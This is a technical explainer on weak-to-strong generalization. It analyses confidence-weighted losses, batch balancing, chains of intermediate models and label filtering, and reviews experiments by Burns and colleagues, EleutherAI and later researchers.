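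At α = 0.5, the unhardened loss cannot sustain a "yes" from the student against a supervisor that leans towards "no". Setting the gradient to zero gives y = q − z·q(1 − q), where y is the weak label, q is the student's probability of "yes" and z is its logit. The right-hand side equals 0.5 when q is 0.5 and rises steadily with q, so each weak label below 0.5 has exactly one resting point, also below 0.5. The student may end up more confident than its supervisor, but it always favours the same answer. At the same α, the hardened version can overrule every soft label.

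Hardening therefore lets the student disagree with the weak labels, but it also treats a prediction of 0.51 as certain, which is the objection Mishra and colleagues raise against hard pseudo-labels. An entropy term protects a student against its own guesses, but it doesn't protect correct answers that the student gives with only moderate confidence. Burns and colleagues found that the hardened version generally worked better when they trained the whole model.

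As with Reed and colleagues' soft targets, the entropy version works only if training differentiates through the self-target. Otherwise it just multiplies the plain gradient by 1 − α, which shrinks it from 0.3 to 0.075 in the example. Adam, the optimizer EleutherAI used, mostly cancels even that effect because it divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients.

### Splitting each batch in half

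Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch of 32 examples, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's predictions were above it. Their datasets were balanced, so about half of the correct answers in a batch should be "yes".

Suppose the student's predictions for a batch of four are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The threshold has to lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose also that the supervisor labeled all four 0.8, and that α is 0.75.

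| Student's prediction | Hardened at 0.5 | Mixed target | Hardened at the batch's midpoint | Mixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 |

The student and the supervisor both predict "yes" for the last two examples, but the loss pushes the student strongly towards "no" on them. If the data are balanced, this is often correct, because a student that predicts "yes" for every example is wrong about half the time. The rule uses only the order of the student's predictions, so it assumes that the student ranks the examples well, even if its probabilities are all too high or too low.

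The rule also serves the same purpose as Arazo and colleagues' penalty, which discourages the model from putting every example in one class. Because the threshold is the batch median, half of the batch always has a hardened prediction of 0, so the model can no longer reduce the loss by answering "yes" to every example.

Even on balanced data, the rule introduces some errors. A random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 examples with the answer "yes". The count is off by about 2.2 on average, so a student that ranks the examples perfectly would still get the wrong hardened prediction on about 7% of them. Those examples are the ones closest to the threshold, and on another pass through the data they land in different batches, where the error may go the other way.

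When the data are unbalanced, this noise becomes a systematic error that recurs in batch after batch. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 24 of the 32 examples in a batch. The rule still hardens 16 predictions to "no", and at least 8 of those must be wrong, however good the ranking. With α at 0.75, the mixed target for "yes" on those examples is at most 0.25, even when the supervisor is certain of "yes".

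Burns and colleagues therefore advise computing the proportion from the weak labels when the classes are unbalanced, and their released code does so. If the weak labels in a batch average 0.25, the code counts the highest quarter of the student's predictions as "yes". This works if the supervisor gets the overall proportion right, which a well-calibrated supervisor does even when many of its individual labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues found their weak labels were typically well calibrated. A supervisor that labels too many examples "yes" would pass that bias on to the student through both the threshold and the labels.

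EleutherAI ran examples through the model one at a time, so it had no batch to rank and instead used the median of the student's latest 32 predictions as the threshold. Some of those predictions came from slightly older versions of the student, but the effect should be close to that of the original rule.

With a moving threshold, whether the model can overrule the supervisor on an example depends on how its prediction ranks against those for other examples. An example keeps its "yes" only while it ranks high enough, so it can lose it when other predictions rise, even if its own stays the same. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing made little or no difference for most pairs of models and most datasets, but improved results significantly in a few cases.

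### Other ways to reward confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for indecision to the ordinary loss. They tested two versions, the entropy and −(q − 0.5)², which falls as the prediction q moves away from 0.5 in either direction. The entropy formula in their appendix has the sign reversed, presumably by mistake, since minimising it as printed would push predictions towards 0.5. Near 0.5, the squared version pushes about half as hard as entropy at the same weight, and both pushes vanish at 0.5. The penalties helped in early tests that trained only a linear layer, but gave negative results on highly unbalanced data and when the rebalancing was left out.

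The product loss multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result so that the target for "yes" and the target for "no" add up to 1:

m = qy / [qy + (1 − q)(1 − y)]

Training treats this target as a fixed number. The target's log-odds are the sum of the student's and the supervisor's log-odds, which is how Bayes' rule combines two independent pieces of evidence. If the student predicts 0.6 and the weak label is 0.3, the target is 0.18 / 0.46 = 0.39.

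When the supervisor leans towards "no", its log-odds are negative, so the target is always below the student's own prediction. The product loss weakens the supervisor's pull on confident students but never pushes any student away from its supervisor. At q = 0.95 the target is 0.89 and the gradient is 0.06, compared with 0.65 under plain training. With limited training, a confident student may keep its answer simply because the label barely moves it. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy formula, weakens the pull in the same way.

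Burns and colleagues report that the geometric mean of the two probabilities gave no improvement over plain training. After rescaling, the geometric mean averages the two log-odds instead of adding them, so the target always lies between the student's prediction and the supervisor's. This may explain the result, since the student would gradually move toward the weak label and end up copying it.

EleutherAI's confidence-window loss is plain cross-entropy against the weak labels, with no self-target. It skips every example on which the student's prediction is further from 0.5 than a set limit, which EleutherAI took from the median confidence of the weak labels. The loss therefore neither reinforces nor corrects confident predictions, and the student learns from the weak labels only where it is unsure.

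The table compares the gradients for a weak label of 0.3. The weighted losses use α = 0.75, the confidence loss uses a threshold of 0.5, and the confidence window uses a limit of 0.2. A positive gradient moves the student towards "no".

| Loss | Student at 0.45 | Student at 0.6 | Student at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Confidence loss | 0.375 | −0.225 | −0.025 |
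| Entropy version | 0.075 | 0.002 | −0.041 |
| Soft self-target, no gradient through it | 0.038 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Product loss | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.168 |
| Confidence window | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0 |

Only the confidence loss and the entropy version can push a student's prediction further from its supervisor's. Of the two, only the confidence loss does this when the student's prediction is just across the decision threshold from the supervisor's.

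Later methods are meant to measure how much to trust the weak labels and the student's own answers. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses several weak supervisors and keeps the structure of the confidence loss, with a weight that grows in the same way. But the student now predicts a distribution over possible probabilities, so it can express how much its sources of labels disagree, and its own hardened answer is included as one more label.

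The AI agents in the project by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic arrived at a method close to the product loss. It combines the weak label with a prior taken from the untuned strong model's answers to several differently worded prompts. It also estimates the supervisor's error rates separately for each example, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the two models agree. When the label seems unreliable, the combined target falls back on the strong model's prior. This addresses a weakness of the product loss, which treats every weak probability as accurate. But the method needs a strong model whose initial answers are informative, and it made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4.

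Another of the agents' methods rewards the strong model's confidence only when its judgements are consistent. The model judges which of two replies is better, and sees each pair in both orders. Its score is its confidence, |2p − 1|, multiplied by a measure of how consistent the two judgements are, where p is the probability it gives to the first reply being better. A model that always picks the first reply with complete certainty has zero entropy, so it incurs no entropy penalty, but it scores 0 here because its two judgements contradict each other. The consistency check catches errors that depend on the order of the replies, but a model that always prefers the longer reply passes it.

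### Why free-form text is harder

The confidence loss requires the supervisor and the student to assign probabilities to the same short list of answers. This works for yes/no questions but not for written answers, where the list would have to contain every possible text.

Applying the loss to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time would avoid this if both models split text the same way, but models from different families usually don't. For example, if the supervisor splits "hello" into "he" and "llo" and the student splits it into "hel" and "lo", the supervisor has no probability for either of the student's pieces.

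Cui and colleagues multiply the supervisor's probabilities for its pieces of a word to get a probability for the whole word, then divide that among the student's pieces. If the supervisor gives its two pieces 0.5 and 0.8, the word gets 0.4. If the student's confidence is 0.9 at its first piece and 0.5 at its second, the method assigns them 0.69 and 0.58, which also multiply to 0.4. The piece on which the student is less confident gets the lower probability. The method assumes that both models are less confident on the same parts of a word.

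Cui and colleagues distribute the remaining probability at each position among the other tokens in proportion to the student's own predictions. The "weak" label therefore already includes some of the student's predictions before the confidence term is added, so α doesn't control the balance between the two models exactly, the way it does in a yes/no task.

The self-target is also harder to interpret. During this kind of training, the student is given the supervisor's answer up to a certain point and predicts the next token. Its hardened prediction therefore continues the supervisor's text and may differ from the answer it would have written itself. If the supervisor's first sentence states a wrong conclusion, the most probable continuation may well be an argument for that conclusion, which the confidence term would then reinforce. Different tokens also don't necessarily mean that the student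 and supervisor disagree, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

Batch balancing has no obvious counterpart for text, because nobody knows what share of positions should contain a given word. Burns and colleagues consider it practical only with few classes. They suggest that the product loss might adapt better to generated text, since it treats each example separately and needs no threshold. Cui and colleagues tried the standard form on slot filling, where the model extracts details such as restaurant names from a spoken request. The confidence term helped the students of all five weak supervisors in classification, but the student of only one in slot filling.

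## Training through a chain of intermediate models

Staged bootstrapping changes where the labels come from and leaves the training loss as it is. It therefore works with any kind of answer, including free-form text, where the confidence loss is awkward to apply. With two intermediate models, the procedure has four steps.

1. Researchers train model 1, the weak supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Model 1 labels a new set of examples, and researchers train model 2 on those labels.
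3. Model 2 labels another new set, and researchers train model 3 on those labels.
4. Model 3 labels a further set for model 4, the strong student.

Only the first model trains on correct labels. Each model starts from its own pretraining, so only labels pass from one model to the next. Using new examples at each step matters because a model partly memorizes the labels it trains on. If model 2 relabeled the examples it had trained on, it would repeat some of model 1's mistakes from memory.

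Burns and colleagues describe training through a chain of models as a long-standing idea in AI alignment, and credit it to earlier writing by Paul Christiano and by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Leike and Sutskever also co-wrote the 2023 paper. In the earlier proposals, people align a model only slightly more capable than they are, then use it to align a smarter one, and so on. People could check the first model's work fairly well, but they would rely on models to check the work of later ones.

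### The chess experiment

Burns and colleagues tested the idea mainly on chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves of a game so far and has to give the best next move. They trained the weak supervisor on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, used 50,000 new puzzles for each later step, and tested the models on 5,000 others. The chain had two intermediate model sizes between the supervisor and the largest student, making three weak-to-strong steps.

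Chess was a promising case for bootstrapping because direct training worked well when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student and badly when it was much smaller. PGR could exceed 40% across small gaps but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student grew.

The chain produced more accurate students than direct training did, with the biggest gains for the largest students. As the gap between supervisor and student widened, accuracy levelled off under direct training but kept rising with the chain. The comparison is slightly uneven because the chain used 150,000 puzzles without ground-truth labels and direct training used 50,000. But the final student trained on 50,000 puzzles in both cases, so the extra puzzles could help it only by improving the earlier models in the chain.

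The GPT-4 models did well on chess puzzles even without puzzle training, because their pretraining data included many chess games, all by players rated at least 1800, a good club level. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors made some large students worse, so that they solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without that training. Some of a chain's advantage over direct training may therefore come from avoiding this loss.

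In preliminary tests, the chain brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR on those tasks stayed about the same or rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened. They conclude that this simple form of staged bootstrapping will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

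### When a chain pays

An invented example makes the condition more precise. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 50 and three successively larger models have ceilings of 60, 70 and 80. Each step moves the score part of the way to the next ceiling:

new score = old score + PGR × (ceiling − old score)

With a PGR of 20% at every step, the first student scores 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 52, the second 52 + 0.2 × 18 = 55.6, and the third 55.6 + 0.2 × 24.4 = 60.5. A single jump from 50 towards 80 would need a PGR of 35% to reach the same score, so the chain scores higher if a direct jump would recover less than that.

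| PGR at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Score after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | PGR of an equally good single jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 52.0 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 35% |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | 54.0 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 61% |
| 40%, 20%, 10% | 54.0 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 32% |
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 51.0 | 54.8 | 64.9 | 50% |

The chess results are consistent with this. If small steps recover 40% of their gaps and a direct jump recovers almost nothing, a chain should easily outperform the direct jump. On the language tasks, however, plain training often recovered more than half of the gap for the largest students. With these ceilings, each step would need a PGR of about 31% to match a direct PGR of 50%.

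Reward modelling fits less well. Direct training recovered roughly 10% of the gap, whatever its size. In the example, three steps at 10% each recover as much as a single jump at 19%, so a chain should have nearly doubled PGR, but Burns and colleagues saw no improvement. Real ceilings are not as evenly spaced as those in the example, and the tests were preliminary. The arithmetic also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the errors a model inherits from its supervisor do not lower the PGR of later steps.

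There is good reason to doubt that assumption. The first student largely averages out its supervisor's random errors, but it may learn the systematic ones and reproduce them in its own labels. The second student then gets labels with fewer errors, but the remaining errors were easy for one pretrained model to learn, so they are probably easy for the next one too.

The last two rows of the table show how large this effect could be. They use the same three PGRs in opposite orders, and the chain whose PGR falls at each step ends more than five points lower. The last step's PGR matters most because that step has the widest gap to close. Its labels have also passed through the most models.

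Another drawback of small steps is that each student is only slightly larger than its supervisor, and larger students copy fewer of a given supervisor's errors. Models of neighbouring sizes in one family may also make similar mistakes to begin with, whereas Goel and colleagues found that students gained most when their mistakes differed from their supervisors'.

### Relabeling with a model of the same size

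The PGR can hardly stay at 20% if the largest model is used in every round, because nothing new enters the process after the first round. If it did stay at 20%, intermediate models would be unnecessary. The largest model could train on the weak labels and relabel the data, then a fresh copy of it could train on the new labels, and so on. With a ceiling of 80, the scores after three rounds would be 56, 60.8 and 64.6. The last score is higher than the 60.5 from the chain of growing models, and enough further rounds would bring the score arbitrarily close to 80.

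EleutherAI tested a form of staged bootstrapping that it calls strong-to-strong training. It trained its 8-billion-parameter student on the weak labels, used that student to relabel the training set, and trained a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on the new labels. It then repeated the relabeling and retraining once. Across the 21 language datasets, neither retrained student was consistently better than the original.

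Relabeling had seemed reasonable because if the first student is more accurate than its supervisor, its labels are better than the weak ones. Even a second copy that imitated those labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student, which limits the harm from overfitting. Relabeling also resembles the confidence loss, since both train a model towards its own predictions, except that relabeling keeps those predictions fixed for a whole training run instead of updating them at every step.

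The results may have been weaker because EleutherAI relabeled the same examples that the first student had trained on, so some of the new labels may have repeated weak labels that the student had memorized. The confidence term in EleutherAI's default training may also have left less room for relabeling to help. EleutherAI itself suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

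EleutherAI also tried generating the new labels with small classifiers. It used the weak labels to fit these classifiers to the pretrained student's internal activations, then trained the student on their predictions. A heavily regularized classifier should pick up whatever the student already represents most strongly and ignore the supervisor's quirks. This method did much worse than ordinary training on many datasets, though it occasionally did better.

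EleutherAI expects that after many rounds of relabeling, the student would settle on whatever distinction is most salient to it, even if that distinction is unrelated to the task. Each round weakens the link to the original labels, and no later step restores it. A chain of increasingly large models has the same weakness, but each step also brings in a model that learned more in pretraining. If staged bootstrapping works, that added knowledge is probably the reason, since relabeling alone achieved so little.

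### How errors grow from step to step

Mathematicians have studied how errors build up in gradual domain adaptation, a related problem in which the model stays the same size while the data change. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to sort photographs of American high school seniors by gender. After training on labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935, it was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973.

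Kumar and colleagues first had this classifier label the later photographs and trained a new one on those labels, which raised accuracy to 77%. They then worked forward through unlabelled photographs from the years in between, labelling each group with the classifier trained on the group before. This raised accuracy to 84%. Neighbouring groups looked similar enough for most of the labels to be right, whereas the jump from 1935 to 1969 was too large.

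For linear classifiers, Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on the loss after one such step:

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρR)] × old loss + best achievable loss + sampling error

Here ρ is the shift in the data, measured as the furthest any example must move to turn one group into the next. The margin, 1/R, is the target distance in training between the examples and the decision boundary. The result holds only if the shift is smaller than the margin (ρR < 1). The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

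The multiplier is at least 2, even for a tiny shift, so the limit grows exponentially with the number of steps. Starting from a loss of 1%, their formula for five steps allows a loss of 64% or more. This is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues construct data on which the loss does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. However, if some classifier separates the classes perfectly at every stage and the first model makes no errors, unlimited data keep the loss at zero throughout.

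Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a limit that grows much more slowly. Write T for the number of steps, Δ for the average distance between neighbouring groups of data, and n for the number of examples in each group. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their limit is

final error ≤ initial error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

Errors add up in the bound of Wang and colleagues, whereas they multiply in the earlier bound of Kumar and colleagues. The two results are compatible because each bound overestimates the loss in different cases. The bound of Wang and colleagues grows with every shift in the data, even when the first classifier is perfect and the true loss stays at zero. The bound of Kumar and colleagues adds nothing in that case, but it multiplies any initial error.

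The newer formula implies that there is a best number of steps. If the total change in the data is fixed and the intermediate groups lie on the shortest path between the two ends, adding steps leaves TΔ unchanged and lowers the last term, but raises T/√n because each round of imitation from limited data adds some error. Wang and colleagues checked this on four datasets, including the school photographs, and found that the error on the final group first fell and then rose as they added steps.

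Later work turns this into practical advice. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) restates the improved limit and uses it to guide the choice of intermediate data. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) summarizes this line of research as recommending that the intermediate groups be spaced evenly between the two ends. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) attributes part of the build-up to labelling each group in a single pass. It proposes labelling one batch at a time and updating the classifier before labelling the next.

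Only part of this theory applies to staged bootstrapping. In the chess experiment, the puzzles at every step came from the same source, so Δ was zero and the models changed instead. Under the formula of Wang and colleagues, the final student should then be at most a little worse than the weak supervisor, by an amount that grows with the number of steps. The formula doesn't predict improvement because it doesn't account for what a larger model learned in pretraining. It would hold even if every student copied its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of 0 at every step.

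The error added by each extra step probably carries over, because every student learns from a limited number of labels and makes some new mistakes. An intermediate model is worth including only if its additional knowledge outweighs those mistakes. The advice on even spacing is harder to apply because there is no agreed measure of distance between two models. Parameter count is a poor substitute if doubling a model's size brings a large gain in ability at one point and hardly any at another.

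Kumar and colleagues also found that self-training needs regularization, even with unlimited data. Without it, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on the photographs and from 88% to 46% on a set of gradually rotating digits. The classifier that produced the labels already fits them perfectly, so training on them need not change its answers. The same may be true of EleutherAI's relabeling test, where a copy of the first student also fit the new labels perfectly.

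### Filtering the labels between steps

If inherited errors are the problem, a chain should do better when it passes on only the labels most likely to be right, but those are hard to identify. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping when accuracy was 70% to 80%. EleutherAI used its small classifiers to discard the tenth of the examples on which they disagreed most with the weak labels. This generally did worse than keeping all the examples.

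*Trust Functions*, by Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, filters the supervisor's answers with a small neural network. The network takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. To train it, the researchers ran the supervisor on questions with known answers and marked each response right or wrong. They then had the supervisor answer questions without known answers and trained the student on the responses with the highest scores.

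The chain ran on chess puzzles, from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, to Qwen3-14B. The small model rarely produced a valid move at first, but after brief training on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers, it solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. About 95% of the moves that the filter kept were correct. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles, and a supervisor this weak would have to attempt around 700,000 for that many of its moves to pass the filter. The filter therefore discards more than nine labels in ten, which is practical for chess puzzles but not for every task.

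The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each student solved. The 4-billion-parameter model already scores differently under chain training than under direct training, so the chain presumably passed through a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, first.

| Source of the labels | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Unfiltered chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
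| Filtered, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered, directly from Qwen3-8B | – | – | 46.1 |
| Filtered chain | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Without filtering, the chain improved the largest student by only one point over direct training, from 38.1 to 39.1. With filtering, it added about four points to an already higher score. The unfiltered chain's lead over direct training fell from 3.1 points at the 4-billion model to 0.5 at the 8-billion model, then rose to 1.0 at the largest. The filtered chain's lead grew from 1.5 to 2.1 to 4.1. One would expect this pattern if inherited errors hold back the later steps and the filter removes most of them.

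The small gain without filtering is weaker evidence against plain chains than it looks, because Qwen3-14B already had a PGR of 94% when trained directly on the unfiltered labels, within two points of the student trained on correct labels. In the experiment by Burns and colleagues, direct training across large gaps recovered almost nothing, so a chain had far more room to improve the result. The difference may partly reflect what the students had to learn. The Qwen models all scored zero before training because they did not answer in the required format, which they could learn even from labels with wrong moves.

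About half of the filtered chain's four-point gain came from having a larger final supervisor, since a single filtered step from Qwen3-8B reached 46.1. The other two points came from the training that supervisor had received earlier in the chain. These results cover only one game and one family of models. On the same puzzles, filtering worked much less well for the OLMo2 family, where the largest student solved 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

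Much of the advantage of filtered weak labels over correct labels came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filter's selection but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, Qwen3-14B still solved 43.6%. The filter favours easier puzzles, but that does not explain the result for large students, since Qwen3-14B solved only 35.9% after training on unfiltered puzzles of matching difficulty. The supervisor's moves were also sometimes better than the official ones, according to the chess program Stockfish. The score with correct labels is therefore not a true upper limit in this experiment.

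The filter's main drawback is that it needs correct labels for each new supervisor in a chain, whereas staged bootstrapping was supposed to need them only at the start. The filter's trust function reads the activations of one particular supervisor, so each supervisor needs its own trust function. The filter ranked a correct move above an incorrect one 84% of the time with 1,000 labelled puzzles and 96% of the time with 50,000. A chain that used 50,000 correct labels for every filter would need more of them than the student it is compared with, which trained on 50,000 in total.

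The labelled examples can come from a different dataset if the format is the same. A filter trained on one large collection of multiple-choice questions ranked answers correctly 92% of the time, on average, on five other collections. A filter trained on chess ranked answers to multiple-choice questions correctly only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Filters also have trouble with questions harder than those they were trained on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to olympiad problems, where only 69% of the answers it kept were correct. A chain meant to go beyond human ability would have to apply filters to questions harder than the labelled ones at every later step, since people can label only questions they can answer.

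## Experiments with the confidence loss in language and vision models

Burns and colleagues, who proposed the confidence loss, got the largest gain measured so far from it in their language experiments. Later tests, with smaller gaps between the models or with data unfamiliar to the supervisor, mostly showed small gains, no difference or small losses.

### The original result

Burns and colleagues compared the confidence loss with plain training on their 22 yes/no language datasets and took the median PGR across datasets for each pair of models. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On a task where the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, that would raise the student's score from 67.5% to 84%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors.

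In the introduction to the same paper, Burns and colleagues write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap under plain training on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Measured from that baseline, the confidence loss adds about 30 points instead of 55. The two baselines may refer to different supervisors or different ways of averaging, but the effect is large on either.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with plain training. The loss also made little difference or lowered accuracy on some datasets, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models scored worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

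Some arithmetic shows why the gap matters. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Write a for the student's accuracy at the point where the confidence term takes hold, b for the supervisor's accuracy, and d for the share of questions on which they disagree. Then

share of disagreements in which the student is right = 1/2 + (a − b) / (2d)

A student that is 5 points more accurate than its supervisor and disagrees with it on 25% of questions is right in 60% of the disagreements. A student that is 25 points more accurate and disagrees on 35% is right in 86% of them. A student less accurate than its supervisor is right in fewer than half, so letting it keep its answers does more harm than good. This is likely to happen on datasets where larger models score worse.

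Burns and colleagues also tried more conventional ways to stop a student from copying its supervisor too closely, including stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank updates (which restrict how much training can change the model), averaging the weights over the course of training, random noise on the weak labels, and a loss function built to tolerate wrong labels. None of these improved on plain training, and neither did training the student to answer reworded versions of a question consistently. They did not tune these methods carefully, but the failures suggest that the confidence loss does more than limit how closely the student fits its labels. The product loss, which also uses the student's predictions, beat plain training on two language tasks, though by less than the confidence loss.

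A student can also learn from weak labels without training if its prompt includes a few labelled examples. Burns and colleagues tried this with five weakly labelled examples on seven of the datasets. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat plain training, but training with the confidence loss generally did better than both. If five examples with flawed labels are enough to match plain training, the largest models must already have been close to solving these tasks. Burns and colleagues suspect this is partly because similar questions appeared in pretraining.

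Other methods gave the best results outside the language datasets. Staged bootstrapping worked best in chess. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues got the best results by adding a round of ordinary language-model training before training on the weak labels. In this round, the student learned to predict the text of the chats and replies, with no data on which reply people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, presumably by making the relevant concepts more salient, and it did not rely on the student's own predictions about which reply was better.

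### Fewer copied errors

The confidence loss should help by letting the student disagree with wrong labels. Burns and colleagues checked this by measuring how often the student agreed with its supervisor on test questions, separately for those the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. The loss lowered agreement considerably, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. The split matters because a student that answered at random would also agree less with its supervisor.

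In a few cases, the student agreed more often with the correct answers, which it never saw, than with the supervisor's labels it was trained on.

Burns and colleagues compared stopping training based on agreement with held-out weak labels to stopping based on correct labels. For supervisor-student pairs with a large gap, stopping based on correct labels raised PGR by 15 points under plain training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss. Stopping at the wrong time therefore lowers PGR less when the student is trained with this loss.

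The confidence loss seems to work partly as automatic early stopping, holding the student's answers in place before it learns the supervisor's errors. But this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Perfect early stopping added about 15 points across large gaps between supervisor and student, whereas the loss added about 55 points for the most extreme pair. These figures cover different sets of models and aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the difference suggests that the loss also leads students to answers that plain training never reaches. This could happen if the student becomes more certain of a correct pattern on some questions and then applies it to others, since it uses the same parameters for all of them.

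Batch balancing probably explains little of the gain, since it rarely made much difference. The "small or neutral effect" mentioned in the appendix that defines the confidence loss refers only to the balancing, not the loss itself.

### A replication with smaller open models

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It set α to 0.5, trained for up to three passes through the data, and decided when to stop based on how well each student predicted held-out weak labels. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example.

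The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets that left room for a difference. EleutherAI ran two one-sided tests of whether the typical effect was positive. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with the spread of the differences, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values, gave p = 0.079. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and EleutherAI calls the evidence weak.

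The results of the two tests look weak for a method that won on 16 of 21 datasets, since 16 or more wins would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time if each dataset were a coin toss. But the method tended to lose by large margins on the other five, which weakened its test results. Working backwards from the Wilcoxon result, those five differences had an average rank of roughly 15 out of 21 when all the differences are ordered from smallest to largest. The confidence loss therefore usually helped a little and occasionally hurt by more, which makes it a poor choice for someone who cannot tell in advance which kind of task they have.

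EleutherAI also tested the entropy version, which leaves the student's prediction unrounded, and the confidence window, which skips examples the student is already confident about. Neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. Of everything EleutherAI tried, including relabeling and filtering, only the hardened confidence loss showed signs of a consistent benefit.

The choice of score may have hidden part of the effect. The area under the curve depends only on how a model ranks examples, so it does not change if all the predictions are too high or too low. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, which is affected by such shifts. If the confidence loss partly works by moving a student's predictions to the right side of 0.5, the improvement would show up only in accuracy.

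EleutherAI itself attributes the result to model size. It estimated where its two models would fall on Burns and colleagues' chart of results against computing power, and found that the loss had made little difference in that region. The estimate assumes that training text increases in proportion to the number of parameters, so that computation grows with the square of model size. A student with 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor would then have used about 256 times as much computation, whereas the widest gap in the original experiments was a factor of about ten million.

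The assumption is doubtful for these models because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than the rule implies for its size. The student was therefore probably further along the chart than EleutherAI estimated, and closer to the region where the loss began to help. The explanation remains plausible, because the loss also did slightly worse than plain training for small students in the original data. But comparing one pair of open models with a chart of GPT-4 models cannot separate the effects of the student's size, the gap between the models, and differences in training.

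### A small weight on the student's own answers

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a modest improvement from the confidence loss in very small models. The supervisors and students were all from the GPT-2 family, and they judged which of two replies to a user was more harmless. The supervisor trained on 4,000 comparisons with correct labels and then labelled another 4,000 for the student, which trained on them for one pass. Each result is an average over three runs.

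They set α to only 0.2 because they worried that the confidence term would be unstable in their small batches of 16 examples. At that setting, with a threshold of 0.5, a student can keep a "yes" only if the weak label is above 0.375. The experiment therefore tests a mild form of the confidence loss, in which the student's prediction can override the weak label only when that label is close to 0.5. That may be why small students gained a little here and lost a little in the original experiments, where α was 0.5.

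Changing the main part of the loss seems to have mattered more. Yao and colleagues compared ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy. The reverse loss pushes the student's log-odds by q(1 − q) times the log-odds of the weak label, where q is the student's probability of "yes". For a student at 0.6 and a weak label of 0.3, the push towards "no" is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for ordinary cross-entropy. For a label of 0.01, it is 1.10, compared with 0.59. The reverse loss therefore gives more weight to confident weak labels and less to uncertain ones.

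In the GPT-2 family, reverse cross-entropy did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 combinations of models and data. Reverse KL divergence, a related loss that stops changing the student once it matches the label, did better than ordinary KL divergence in all 12. The advantage was smaller in the Pythia family, where the reverse losses did better in 7 of 12. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the better Pythia supervisors made fewer errors, which left fewer for the reverse losses to filter out.

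Students trained with reverse cross-entropy and the confidence term consistently outperformed those trained with ordinary cross-entropy and the same term. But relying on a supervisor's confidence works only if that confidence tracks its accuracy. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL divergence may amplify a weak model's biases and any extreme noise in its labels.

### When the data are unfamiliar to the supervisor

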